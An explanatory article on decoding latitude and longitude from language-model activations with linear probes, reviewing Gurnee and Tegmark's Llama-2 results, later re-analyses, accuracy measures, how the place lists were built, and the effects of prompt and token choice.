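# How layer, model size, place type and prompt affect the coordinates decoded from language models

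## How coordinates are read out of a language model

A coordinate probe is a regression that predicts the latitude and longitude of a place from the numbers a language model computes while processing the place's name. The researcher fits the regression on places with known coordinates and leaves the language model unchanged. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) fitted probes to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and obtained a recognisable map of the world.

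The map is interesting because Llama-2 was trained only on text. Gurnee and Tegmark took it as evidence that the model had learned something of the layout of the world, beyond word statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replies that decoding accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish between the two. The interpretation depends heavily on the details of the experiment, especially which places the researcher withholds when fitting the probe.

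### From a name to an activation

A language model predicts the next token of a text. A token is a chunk from a fixed vocabulary, often only a piece of a word. "St. Peter's Basilica", one of the entries in Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places, might become "St", ".", "Peter", "'s", "Bas" and "ilica", though the split varies between models. The tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, split 97% of the names Barenholtz examined into more than one token, and the median name took three tokens.

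The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. The vector has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model (7 billion parameters), and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B, the largest. Researchers call this starting point layer 0. At layer 0, the token "ilica" has the same vector in every basilica's name, because the model has not yet combined it with information from the tokens before it.

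Llama-2-7B then applies 32 layers in turn. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the vector already there:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{update}_{\ell}$$

The running total $h$ is the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is an activation. In each update, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones (never the reverse, in models of this type), and a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The last token of the name, or name token, is therefore the only one in the name whose activation can reflect the whole name. Gurnee and Tegmark took their readings there. By the middle layers, the activation at "ilica" can contain information about Peter, the Vatican and Rome that the token alone lacks.

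### From an activation to a latitude and longitude

To fit a probe, the researcher picks a layer, runs every name through the model and saves one activation per name. The activations form a table $A$ with a row for each of the $n$ places and a column for each of the $d$ numbers in an activation. A second table, $Y$, holds the $n$ true latitudes and longitudes. The probe is a table of weights $W$, with one column for latitude and one for longitude, and its predictions are the product $AW$. For the basilica, the probe multiplies each of the activation's 4,096 numbers by the matching latitude weight and adds up the results, then does the same with the longitude weights. Suppose the two sums come to 43.1° N and 10.8° E. That prediction would land in southern Tuscany, about 190 km from the basilica's true position at 41.9° N, 12.5° E.

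Gurnee and Tegmark found the weights by ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The term $\|Y - AW\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared errors, in degrees, over the training places. The penalty $\lambda \|W\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher chooses. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $(A^\top A + \lambda I)W = A^\top Y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and solving for $W$ gives the closed form on the right.

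A probe on Llama-2-7B has 8,192 weights, enough to fit many accidental patterns in the training places that do not carry over to other places, such as an activation that happens to be high for four Norwegian villages. The penalty raises the loss of any fit that uses large weights to match such patterns. With a single input number $a$ and target coordinate $y$, the weight is $\sum ay / (\sum a^2 + \lambda)$. If $\sum ay = 200$ and $\sum a^2 = 100$, the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 with $\lambda = 100$. If the input varies more strongly, so that $\sum ay = 20{,}000$ and $\sum a^2 = 10{,}000$, the same penalty only lowers the weight from 2 to 1.98. Ridge regression therefore has little effect along directions in which activations vary strongly between places, and mainly shrinks the weights along directions in which they vary little. With an enormous $\lambda$, all weights shrink towards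 zero and the probe predicts the same point for every place, which is the average of the training places if the probe has a fitted intercept, as Barenholtz's does.

Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training places, without using the test places. For each candidate value, this procedure predicts each training place's coordinates from a probe fitted to all the others, then selects the value with the smallest error. Ridge regression has an algebraic shortcut that gives all these errors from one fit, which avoids fitting tens of thousands of probes.

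### The 2023 experiment and its 2026 re-analysis

Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset has 39,585 entries, including cities, lakes and buildings. They ran the names through three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion. They fitted a separate probe at every layer of each model. Their main result, from 2023, is an R² of 0.911 for world places with Llama-2-70B, read 60% of the way through the layers. At the same relative depth, the 13B model reached 0.896 and the 7B model 0.881.

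For these figures, Gurnee and Tegmark set aside a random portion of the places, fitted the probe on the rest and scored it on the portion set aside. The training set normally still includes many places in the same country as a test place. If Lyon is in the test set, then Paris, Marseille and many French railway stations are probably in the training set. High accuracy on such a random split shows that the probe works on new names in countries that the training set covers. Gurnee and Tegmark also withheld whole countries, which is a much harder test.

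Barenholtz tested how much of this accuracy static word vectors could match. These are a far simpler representation, with one fixed vector per word, learned from which words occur together. For a fair comparison, he extracted new activations from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B on the same places, reusing Gurnee and Tegmark's released places and train-test split. He read ten of each model's layers, including layer 0, and chose one without looking at the test places. He split the training places 80/20, fitted a probe for each layer on the larger part, and kept the layer that did best on the smaller part. For places, this was layer 24 in both models.

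His Llama-2-7B probe reached an R² of 0.87, close to the published 0.88 even though he read the model at a different depth. Pythia-2.8B reached 0.74. The basic result was therefore replicated, and the two papers disagree about how to interpret it. Researchers still use the method on newer models. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, include layer-by-layer probing in a study of models that they trained further on descriptions of places in Los Angeles and London.

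### Measures of accuracy

R², the figure that all these papers report, compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy competitor that predicts the mean for every place:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y$ is a true latitude or longitude, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the mean. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the mean scores 0, and predictions worse than the mean score below 0. Modell (2026) explains this scale in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, which fits probes to Llama-2-7B on Gurnee and Tegmark's United States places. For the world map, Gurnee and Tegmark average the scores for latitude and longitude.

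Decoded coordinates can have large errors even when R² is 0.911. The remaining 8.9% of the variance corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 30% of a standard deviation, since $\sqrt{0.089} \approx 0.30$. If the longitudes in a dataset have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, that error is 21 degrees, more than the width of France. R² is also calculated from squared errors, so one place misplaced by 100 degrees counts as much as 400 places misplaced by 5 degrees.

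A further difficulty is that R² does not show how hard the task was. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score between a floor, meaning what some simple input already predicts, and a ceiling, meaning what the full input could predict at best. The useful quantity is then

$$\frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If the ceiling is 1, an R² of 0.6 covers 60% of the available range when the floor is 0, but only 20% when the floor is 0.5. The floor matters for place names because the words in a name, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", can reveal a good deal about where the place is.

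Spearman's rank correlation is the correlation between the places' ranks by true longitude and their ranks by predicted longitude, so it measures only their order and not the size of the errors. If a probe halved every place's distance from the mean longitude, the rank correlation would be 1 and R² would be 0.75. If it instead shifted every place east by one standard deviation, the rank correlation would still be 1, but R² would be 0. A high rank correlation with a low R² therefore suggests that the places are in the right order but on the wrong scale or shifted as a whole.

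Neither measure accounts for how crowded a region is. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a 500 km error is far more serious for a city on the East Coast of the United States than for one in Siberia. Boston, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington are all within 500 km of New York, so a prediction that far off fails to distinguish New York from those cities. In much of Siberia, there may be hardly any other place in the dataset within that distance. They therefore use the proximity error, which measures how many of the probe's predictions land closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place does.

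If a probe makes 1,000 predictions, one of them for Lyon, and 71 of the others land closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own prediction does, Lyon's proximity error is 71/1,000, or 0.071. Lower is better, and chance is 0.5, because on average half of the other predictions will land closer to Lyon than a prediction that has nothing to do with it. 0.071 is also the figure, averaged over countries, that Gurnee and Tegmark report for Llama-2-70B on world places under the random split. The proximity error depends on which other places are in the dataset. Adding 500 French villages would probably change Lyon's error, even though its own prediction stayed the same.

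Median distance error is the simplest measure. Half of the predictions fall within this distance of the true location. Barenholtz found a median of 758 km for Llama-2-7B and 1,192 km for Pythia-2.8B. He computed both on the 5,984 test places for which he also had a vector learned from Wikipedia, and these are somewhat easier than the rest. The median doesn't depend on how large the errors in the worst half are, so it can rank models differently from R². The Wikipedia vectors, one fixed vector per article, scored an R² of 0.79 on both coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B's 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude. Yet their median error was 2,448 km, about twice Pythia's. Presumably Pythia's predictions are more accurate for most places but have larger errors for a minority.

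All these measures can look good if the probe only gets the country right. Barenholtz therefore also computes a within-country correlation, which tests whether the probe captures the relative positions of places inside a country, regardless of where it puts the country as a whole. He subtracts each country's average from the true coordinates of its test places, subtracts the average prediction for that country from the predictions, and correlates the two sets of differences, pooled over all countries. For example, Lille, Lyon and Marseille lie at 50.6°, 45.8° and 43.3° N. Their average is 46.6°, so relative to France they lie at +4.0, −0.8 and −3.3 degrees. A probe that put all three at 46.6° would be off by 4 degrees at most, which barely lowers a worldwide R², but it would contribute nothing to the within-country correlation. A probe that put all three 10 degrees too far south would keep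 their spacing and do perfectly on this measure.

### Decoding and use

A successful probe shows that a regression can extract information about location from the model's activations, but not that the model uses this information when it produces text. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this, and add that the probe may be assembling its coordinates from simpler features that the model does use.

Their source for the warning is Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), who in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* tested whether probes could find information that was useless for a network's task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. The other version was the same size but had mixed tenses. They then fitted probes to predict a sentence's tense from each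 network's internal vectors. For one of their architectures, the probe was right 82.8% of the time with the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% with the other, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started from. In a related comparison on the full training data, replacing these with random vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. The networks are far smaller than Llama-2, but the same worry applies directly to place names, because the vectors for the words may already contain geographic information.

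Showing that a model uses the information a probe decodes requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons in Llama-2-7B whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and set one at a time to zero while the model processed Wikipedia text. Zeroing one of them made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. The loss rose by 1.97, which, assuming the usual unit of nats, means the probability of the right word fell to about a seventh. This is decent evidence that the neuron matters for something geographical. But they tried only two such neurons and list only the ten worst-hit contexts for each, and naming a continent does not require coordinates.

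In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". Halfway through the layers, they slightly shifted the activation of the city's name to move the probe's prediction closer to or further from the city's true location. Moving the prediction closer raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving it away reduced accuracy to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suspect that the gain was small because the model was already performing near its best.

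A less favourable explanation is that eighty steps away from the truth may leave the activation in a state that no real city name produces, in which case the model might fail at any question about the city. Chen and colleagues' more informative test moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. As expected, the scores for South American countries rose and those for Asian countries fell, but not by enough to change the answer. These scores came from a separate classifier that they had trained on the model's last layer, so they are only indirect evidence of what the model itself would have written. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also objects that Chen and colleagues counted answers as right or wrong against the true geography, when a language model should be judged by how probable a given answer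 is.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests that a probe's weights can mix features the model uses with features it does not. Its experiments, which concern behavioural states rather than geography, split activations into separate features. They then removed either the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output, or an equal number that mattered only to the probe. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more often. A coordinate probe's accuracy does not show how its weights divide between these two kinds of feature.

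The evidence that language models use the representations decoded from them is better for dates than for places. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single "time neuron" at different values, which changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. Modell steered Llama-2-7B's activations along a curve that represents time and could push the model towards a release year he chose. He also recovered a curved surface that represents places in the United States, but he tested steering only for time.

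## Choosing the places: cities, landmarks, countries and street-level sites

A probing experiment starts with a list of places whose coordinates are known. Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists: a World set of 39,585 names, a USA set of 29,997 and a New York City set of 19,838. Probes of Llama-2-70B at the same relative depth give an R² of 0.911 for the world, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York. They had expected the lowest score for New York because most of its places are obscure. But the lists also differ in scale, in how much the names reveal about location and in how strictly they separate training places from test places.

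### Sources and skews

The World set comes from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark queried it for populated places, natural places and structures such as buildings and railway stations. They kept only entries whose Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 page views between 2018 and 2020, as a rough test of whether a language model was likely to know the place. This threshold is fewer than five views a day, so many minor places pass it.

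They used only English Wikipedia, and the list leans towards English-speaking countries as a result. Barenholtz sorted about 32,600 of the places by continent and counted 3,526 in Oceania but only 2,406 in Africa, which has roughly thirty times as many people. (He counted only names with at least one word in the vocabulary of GloVe, a set of static word vectors, which may itself favour English names.)

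Gurnee and Tegmark also noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the list than any other country. If most names ending in "railway station" are British, a probe can lower its error by moving every such name towards 53° N, 2° W, regardless of the rest of the name. This would misplace a station in India, but it would still lower the average test error under a random split, because the test set would have about the same share of British stations as the training set.

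For the USA set, Gurnee and Tegmark took the American structures and natural places from the World set and added colleges from DBpedia and cities, counties and ZIP codes from census data. They left out cities with fewer than 500 people, thinly populated ZIP codes and everything outside the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. Some names were ambiguous, such as Washington County, which 31 counties share. They dropped duplicated city and county names unless one place had at least twice the population of the next largest place with that name. Under this rule Portland, Oregon, would stay, because it is about ten times the size of Portland, Maine, while Springfield would go, because the Springfields in Missouri and Massachusetts are similar in size. The rule gives each name a single sensible answer, which probably also makes the task easier.

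The New York set comes from the city government's list of points of interest, which includes schools, places of worship, transit stops, bridges and public housing. Gurnee and Tegmark removed many entries for buoys but mention no filter for prominence, so the set presumably includes many buildings that few people outside the neighbourhood have heard of.

The New York set also has a stricter train-test split. Many entries belong to a larger complex, such as LaGuardia Airport or New York University, and Gurnee and Tegmark keep each complex on one side of the split. Otherwise a probe fitted on one LaGuardia terminal could locate another just by placing it near the first. They describe no such grouping for the World set, where a British town may be in the training data and its railway station in the test data.

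### Regional information in the names

About a quarter of the World names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". In that form, the name token would have belonged to "Iowa", and the probe would have read the activation of a state's name. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore moved the state to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the name token belongs to "County". This removes the most direct shortcut, but the activation can still contain information about "Iowa" from earlier in the name.

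Keeping the state in the name made sense because five states have a Dallas County. But a probe can estimate a county's location from the state alone. A probe that detected only "Iowa" and predicted the centre of the state would miss the centre of Dallas County, Iowa, by about 60 km, far less than the 758 km median error of Barenholtz's Llama-2-7B probe. Iowa has 99 counties, and if all of them are in the list, a random split that sets aside a fifth of the names leaves about 80 in the training data, which is plenty for a probe to learn where Iowa is.

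ZIP codes in the USA set have a similar problem. Their first digit runs from 0 in the Northeast to 9 on the Pacific coast, so a model that has learned this convention can roughly locate a ZIP code without any information about the neighbourhood.

Barenholtz's word vectors give some idea of how well the words in a name alone predict a place's location. He represented each World place by the average of the static vectors for the words in its name, and probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the set of vectors. With 0.59 as the baseline, Llama-2-70B's R² of 0.911 is 78% of the way to a perfect score of 1. Neither Barenholtz nor Gurnee and Tegmark report a separate score for names that include a state or province, so the effect of those modifiers on the 0.911 is unknown.

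### Why New York scores lowest

R² depends on how spread out the places in the list are, so a city's score is hard to compare with the world's. New York's R² of 0.359 means a typical error of about 80% of a standard deviation, against 30% for the world. Suppose latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees in the World set and 9 km in the New York set. The typical north–south error is then about 830 km for the world and 7 km for New York. In kilometres, the New York probe is more than a hundred times as precise, but always guessing the middle of the city would give a typical error of just 9 km.

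The proximity error, which doesn't depend on the units, puts the three lists in the same order as R² does, so New York's low score is not just an artefact of R². Gurnee and Tegmark report errors of 0.071 for the world, 0.121 for the United States (averaged over states) and 0.262 for New York (averaged over boroughs).

Obscurity is one plausible cause. Another is scale, since separating two streets in Queens requires finer information than separating Peru from Poland, even when the streets are famous. Ambiguity could also contribute, because many cities have a "City Hall", but Gurnee and Tegmark found that a prompt placing the name in New York made little or no difference. The New York and World sets differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of obscurity.

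Newer evidence also suggests that the street level is difficult. Chu and colleagues clustered language models' activations for locations across Los Angeles and plotted the clusters on a map. In models not tuned for the task, the clusters were scattered almost at random. Tuned models had lower probing errors, and in some versions their clusters formed continuous regions. For GPT-OSS, a text-only model, the clusters stayed disorganised when the model received the location as text but formed coherent regions when it received a continuous encoding. These results are not directly comparable with New York's 0.359, because Chu and colleagues used query locations instead of place names and clustered the activations at the token where the model generates its answer.

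### Do obscure places do worse?

A better test of the obscurity explanation is to compare well-known and little-known places within one list. Barenholtz's data allow a version of this for the World set, because his Wikipedia vectors cover 89% of the places. The other 11% are probably more obscure on average, though he matched places to articles by name, so a well-known place could also lack a vector if its name was written differently.

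He fitted each probe on all the training places and then scored the two groups of test places separately:

| R² (latitude / longitude) | 5,995 places with a Wikipedia vector | 695 places without one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 |

The drop for Llama-2-7B is large and in the direction that Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation predicts. Part of it could be an artefact, because the same errors give a lower R² when the places lie closer together. In a parallel experiment on historical figures, Barenholtz found that the group without vectors had about two-thirds as much variance in death years as the group with them. He doesn't report the ratio for places, but if it were also two-thirds, Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude would fall from 0.89 to 0.84 with no change in the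 errors, so most of the drop to 0.70 would remain.

The GloVe row fits the obscurity explanation less well. The GloVe averages depend only on the words in the name, yet their score falls by a similar amount. Perhaps obscure places tend to have less informative names, made up of rarer or more ambiguous words. If so, Llama-2-7B's drop may reflect the names as well as gaps in what the model learned about the places.

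Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, fitted ridge probes to several sizes of Pythia on the World names. For places with a listed population, they found no correlation between population and squared error. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that small places have larger errors, but population is a poor measure of fame. Venice, for example, has fewer inhabitants than hundreds of Chinese cities but appears in far more English text.

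Godey and colleagues also counted how often each country's name appears in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. Errors were somewhat lower for places in frequently named countries, but the correlation was mild, and it was not statistically significant for the smallest model. They did not count the names of the places themselves because many are also ordinary words. For example, a search for Fully, a town in Switzerland, would mostly find the adverb.

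Even the link with country names is hard to interpret. A country that English text mentions often is also likely to have many places in a dataset built from English Wikipedia, so the probe has more training examples from that country. Lower errors for that country could come from the language model, the probe or both. Fitting the probe on the same number of places from every country would help separate the two effects.

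Obscurity probably lowers accuracy, and Barenholtz's split is the best evidence for this. Nobody seems to have tested whether obscurity explains the New York results. A study could test this by scoring famous and obscure New York places separately, or by building a list of equally famous places in one city.

### Whether cities and lakes share a direction

Each list mixes several types of place. The model might store the latitudes of cities along one direction in its activations and the latitudes of lakes along an unrelated one, and a probe fitted on both could add the two directions.

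Suppose a city at latitude $y$ has the activation $yu$ and a lake at the same latitude has the activation $yv$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A probe with the weights $w = u + v$ gets both right:

$$w \cdot (yu) = y(u \cdot u + v \cdot u) = y, \qquad w \cdot (yv) = y(u \cdot v + v \cdot v) = y$$

The probe would then have a single direction for latitude, even though the model has no such direction. To rule this out, Gurnee and Tegmark used an entity-type holdout, in which they left out one type of place when fitting the probe and then tested it on that type. In the example, a probe fitted only on cities would have the weights $w = u$. Its prediction for a lake would be $y(u \cdot v) = 0$, so it would predict the same latitude for every lake.

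Gurnee and Tegmark report the proximity error, averaged over the types they held out. For Llama-2-70B, it rises only moderately:

| | World | USA | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type included in training | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.266 |
| Type held out | 0.147 | 0.203 | 0.322 |
| Share of the advantage over chance lost | 9% | 9% | 24% |

The last row gives the increase in error as a share of the probe's original advantage over chance, which is an error of 0.5. For the World set, the error rises by 0.034 and the original advantage was 0.387, so the probe loses 9% of its advantage. If the directions for different place types were entirely separate, it would have lost nearly all of it. The result is good evidence that these directions overlap, most clearly in the World and USA sets.

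The two directions could still differ. If $u \cdot v$ were 0.5 in the example above, a probe fitted on cities would halve the latitudes of lakes, placing one at 30° N instead of 60° N and another at 20° N instead of 40° N. The lakes would be in the right order, and the proximity error could still be well below 0.5.

Gurnee and Tegmark also never held out a type that made up the majority of the training data, such as populated places in the World set. Their results therefore show that a probe fitted largely on towns and cities can locate other kinds of place. It is unknown whether a probe fitted on lakes and buildings could locate cities. The paper also reports averages without separate scores for types such as natural landmarks, which hides differences between types.

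Cities and towns may be easier to decode than other places, though the evidence is indirect. With all types in the training data, the World proximity error is 0.113 when averaged over the types that Gurnee and Tegmark held out, but 0.071 when averaged over countries, with populated places included. They attribute part of the gap to the first average leaving out populated places, the majority type. The two averages also weight the places differently, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much easier cities are.

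A more basic limitation is that holding out lakes does not hold out the regions they are in. A probe tested on a Finnish lake has still been trained on Finnish towns. If the model has an "in Finland" feature that is active for both, the probe could learn Finland's coordinates from the towns and apply them to the lake, even if the model had no representation of latitude. Shared words in names can have the same effect, since a railway station is usually named after its town. The entity-type holdout therefore tests whether types share geographical information, which could be coordinates, countries or something else.

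### Neurons and components

Gurnee and Tegmark's other evidence for a shared representation comes from individual neurons in the Llama-2 models. They projected the places' activations onto the weights of the neurons most similar to the probe, and the results tracked the places' true coordinates for every entity type in their datasets. This is informative because the neurons' weights come from training on next-token prediction, not from fitting to coordinates. If a neuron's weights combined separate directions for cities and lakes, the language model itself would be adding them, which would already be a kind of shared representation.

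However, a neuron can track location without representing coordinates. When Gurnee and Tegmark set one of their space neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, the ten worst-affected contexts were all about climate. In several, the correct continuation was "Aw" or "Am", the Köppen codes for tropical savanna and tropical monsoon climates. A neuron that responds to tropical places would correlate with latitude for cities, lakes and airports alike.

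The model's activations also differ by place type. Gurnee and Tegmark computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions of greatest variation, and found that the first several separated the types. A place's type therefore accounts for more of the variation than its location does.

This is compatible with a shared direction for latitude. The cities and the lakes could form two copies of the same map at different positions in activation space. A probe fitted only on cities might then place all lakes too far north by the same amount, because its training data included no lakes to correct for the distance between the copies. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect an error of this kind in their data on songs, films and books, where holding out a type made the proximity error much worse but left the rank correlation high. They don't say whether the extra error for places is a shift.

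Later work has looked for shared features with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a group of features in Mistral-7B, an open model, that is active for cities ("Chicago"), countries ("France") and continents ("Europe"). The demonstration uses only three fixed sentences, and a group that only marks place names would behave the same way. In *Geospatial mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) tested location more directly. They checked features for spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, and found spatial patterns related to where the places are.

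### Countries as places

The list can also include countries, each represented by a single point. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) located each country at its centroid and scored 249 countries and territories separately from 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put the names into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and fitted probes to GPT-2 and to two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. These models are small by later standards, with at most a few hundred million parameters. They also probed Word2Vec, a set of static word vectors.

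The best linear probe for cities, on the larger BERT model, had a mean error of 3,077 km. The same model's error for countries was 4,488 km. To see what a probe could achieve without geographical information, Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the names and refitted the probe, which gave errors of 6,911 km for cities and 8,394 km for countries. Using the real coordinates reduced the error by 55% for cities and 47% for countries. Cities had the lower error for all six representations, with both linear and nonlinear probes. Word2Vec did about as well as the language models, and Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models encoded only limited geographical information.

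The models did not necessarily know cities better than countries. The probes had about 2,800 cities to learn from but only about 200 countries at a time. A test city such as Lyon usually had other French cities in the training data, but when France was the test country, the training data had no other French entry. A country's centroid can also be an odd target. Russia's is in Siberia, more than 3,000 km east of Moscow, and most text about Russia is presumably about other regions.

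No later study seems to decode coordinates from activations and report cities, landmarks and countries separately. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) probes the activations of newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, but only for relations such as "north of" and "close to" between wards in British metropolitan districts.

Some studies score the models' written answers instead. In *Measuring Geographic Diversity of Foundation Models* (2024), a text version of GPT-4 correctly named 55% of bays and 51% of seas and did worst on valleys, although the test had only 15 valleys. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on matching coordinates to places, and all of them did best with countries, followed by provinces and then cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 96.5% for countries, 72.9% for provinces and 23.0% for cities. Liétard and colleagues'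 probes had lower errors for cities than for countries, but the tasks are very different. Naming the country that contains a point requires much less precision than naming the city, whereas predicting a country's centroid is no easier than predicting a city's position.

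## Choosing the prompt and the token to read

The researcher has to decide what text to give the model with each place name, and at which token to record the activation. The simplest choice is to give only the name and record the activation at the name token. Barenholtz did this for the World places, and Modell did it for places in the United States, such as "Lake of the Ozarks".

Even when the prompt is only a name, a special token marking the beginning of the text is often added before it. Models of this kind tend to have abnormally large activations at the first token, whatever it is. Without the marker, a single-token name would come first and tend to have these large activations. Barenholtz mentions the marker only for Llama-2. If he left it out for Pythia, this would have affected few of his readings, since only 3% of the names are single tokens for Pythia.

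### The prompts Gurnee and Tegmark compared

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the accuracy depends on the text around the name. They ran the names through the Llama-2 models with several prompts, recorded the name token's activation each time and measured R² on held-out places:

| Text given to the model | Effect on R², compared with the bare name |
|---|---|
| A question, such as "What is the latitude and longitude of", then the name | Little or none |
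| A question that also says the place is in the United States or New York City (for those two lists) | Little or none |
| Ten random tokens, then the name | Marked drop |
| The name in capitals (for some lists) | Smaller drop |

They show the scores in charts and describe the differences only in words. The size of the drop from random tokens surprised them.

Each prompt had its own set of activations and, it appears, its own probe. The result for questions therefore shows that a probe can do about equally well with or without the question, but not that the same probe works in both cases. A probe fitted to bare names might put every place 20 degrees too far east when applied to questions, and this comparison would not reveal it.

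### What the name token can reflect

All of these prompts put the extra text before the name. This was necessary in Llama-2 because attention only carries information forwards, so text after the name cannot change the activation at the name token.

Godey and colleagues, for example, used the prompt "Where is X in the world?" and read the activation at the last token of X. In Pythia or Llama-2, the words "in the world?" don't affect that activation, so the effective prompt is just "Where is X". "Where is Lyon playing tonight?" would give the same activation at "Lyon" because it is identical to "Where is Lyon in the world?" up to that point.

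Godey and colleagues also applied the prompt to BERT, RoBERTa and other two-way encoders, in which every token can draw on the tokens on both sides. In these models, the activation at "Lyon" can reflect the whole question. The words after the name are the same for every place, so they contain no information about where any of them is, but they could still help the model interpret the name. After "Where is Paris", for example, the next word could be "Texas" or "Hilton", and an encoder's activation at "Paris" can reflect which one follows, while a left-to-right model's cannot. The comparison between the two kinds of model therefore involves slightly different prompts in practice, even though the wording is the same.

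The rule also affects how a researcher can resolve ambiguous names. Adding the state afterwards, as in "Verona, New Jersey", leaves the activation at "Verona" the same as for the Italian city. Putting the state first, as in "New Jersey's Verona", can change it. The order in "Iowa's Dallas County" therefore allows the state's name to affect the activations at the county's name, as well as keeping the state's name off the last token.

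### Why a question might add little

Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that it is useful for a left-to-right model to gather information at a name before any question about it arrives. The model computes the activations at "Lyon" once and cannot revise them after reading later words. The text may go on to mention the Rhône, the local football club or the train to Paris, and attention lets those later tokens use the information already gathered at "Lyon". Training lowers the prediction error on all these continuations, so it should favour weights that gather many generally useful facts at the name.

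This fits earlier research on factual recall. Gurnee and Tegmark cite several studies in which the early and middle layers add information about the subject of a sentence, typically at the subject's last token. If the model retrieves a place's location by default, asking for it explicitly would make little difference.

However, a probe would also have similar accuracy with and without a question if the name token held only the country, for example if the model retrieved "in France" at every mention of Lyon. The prompt comparison therefore supports the idea that the model retrieves geographical information by default, but it doesn't show whether that information takes the form of coordinates.

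The argument still allows for earlier context to have an influence. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) discusses questions in which a date comes either before or after a word such as "president". If the date comes first, the model might retrieve only facts about the right years when it processes "president". The study offers this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The equivalent for places would be mentioning Texas before "Paris".

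Gurnee and Tegmark's hints about the United States and New York are a weak version of that test. A hint that is the same for every name contains no information about where one place lies relative to another. It can only help with names that the model would otherwise assign to the wrong place, and the USA list has relatively few of these because Gurnee and Tegmark had already removed most duplicated city and county names. The New York list leaves more room for improvement because it includes names like "City Hall", which other cities also use. But if the model encodes almost nothing about a particular school in Queens, a hint that the school is in New York won't supply the street.

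### Why random tokens and capitals do more harm

The words "What is the latitude and longitude of" contain no more information about Lyon's latitude than ten random tokens do. But the question is the same for every place, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark drew new random tokens for each name.

As a simplification, suppose the prompt adds a vector $c$ to the activation $s_i$ that place $i$ would have as a bare name. A probe with weights $w$ and intercept $b$ then predicts

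$$\hat{y}_i = w \cdot (s_i + c) + b = w \cdot s_i + (w \cdot c + b)$$

The term $w \cdot c$ is the same for all places, so fitting the probe to the new activations changes only the intercept $b$. With random tokens, the added vector $c_i$ differs from place to place, so $w \cdot c_i$ becomes an error that the intercept can't remove. If the dataset's longitudes have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, errors with a standard deviation of 20 degrees that are unrelated to the probe's other errors lower R² by $(20/70)^2 \approx 0.08$. The probe can reduce these errors by giving less weight to directions in which the random tokens have large effects, but this may lose geographical information.

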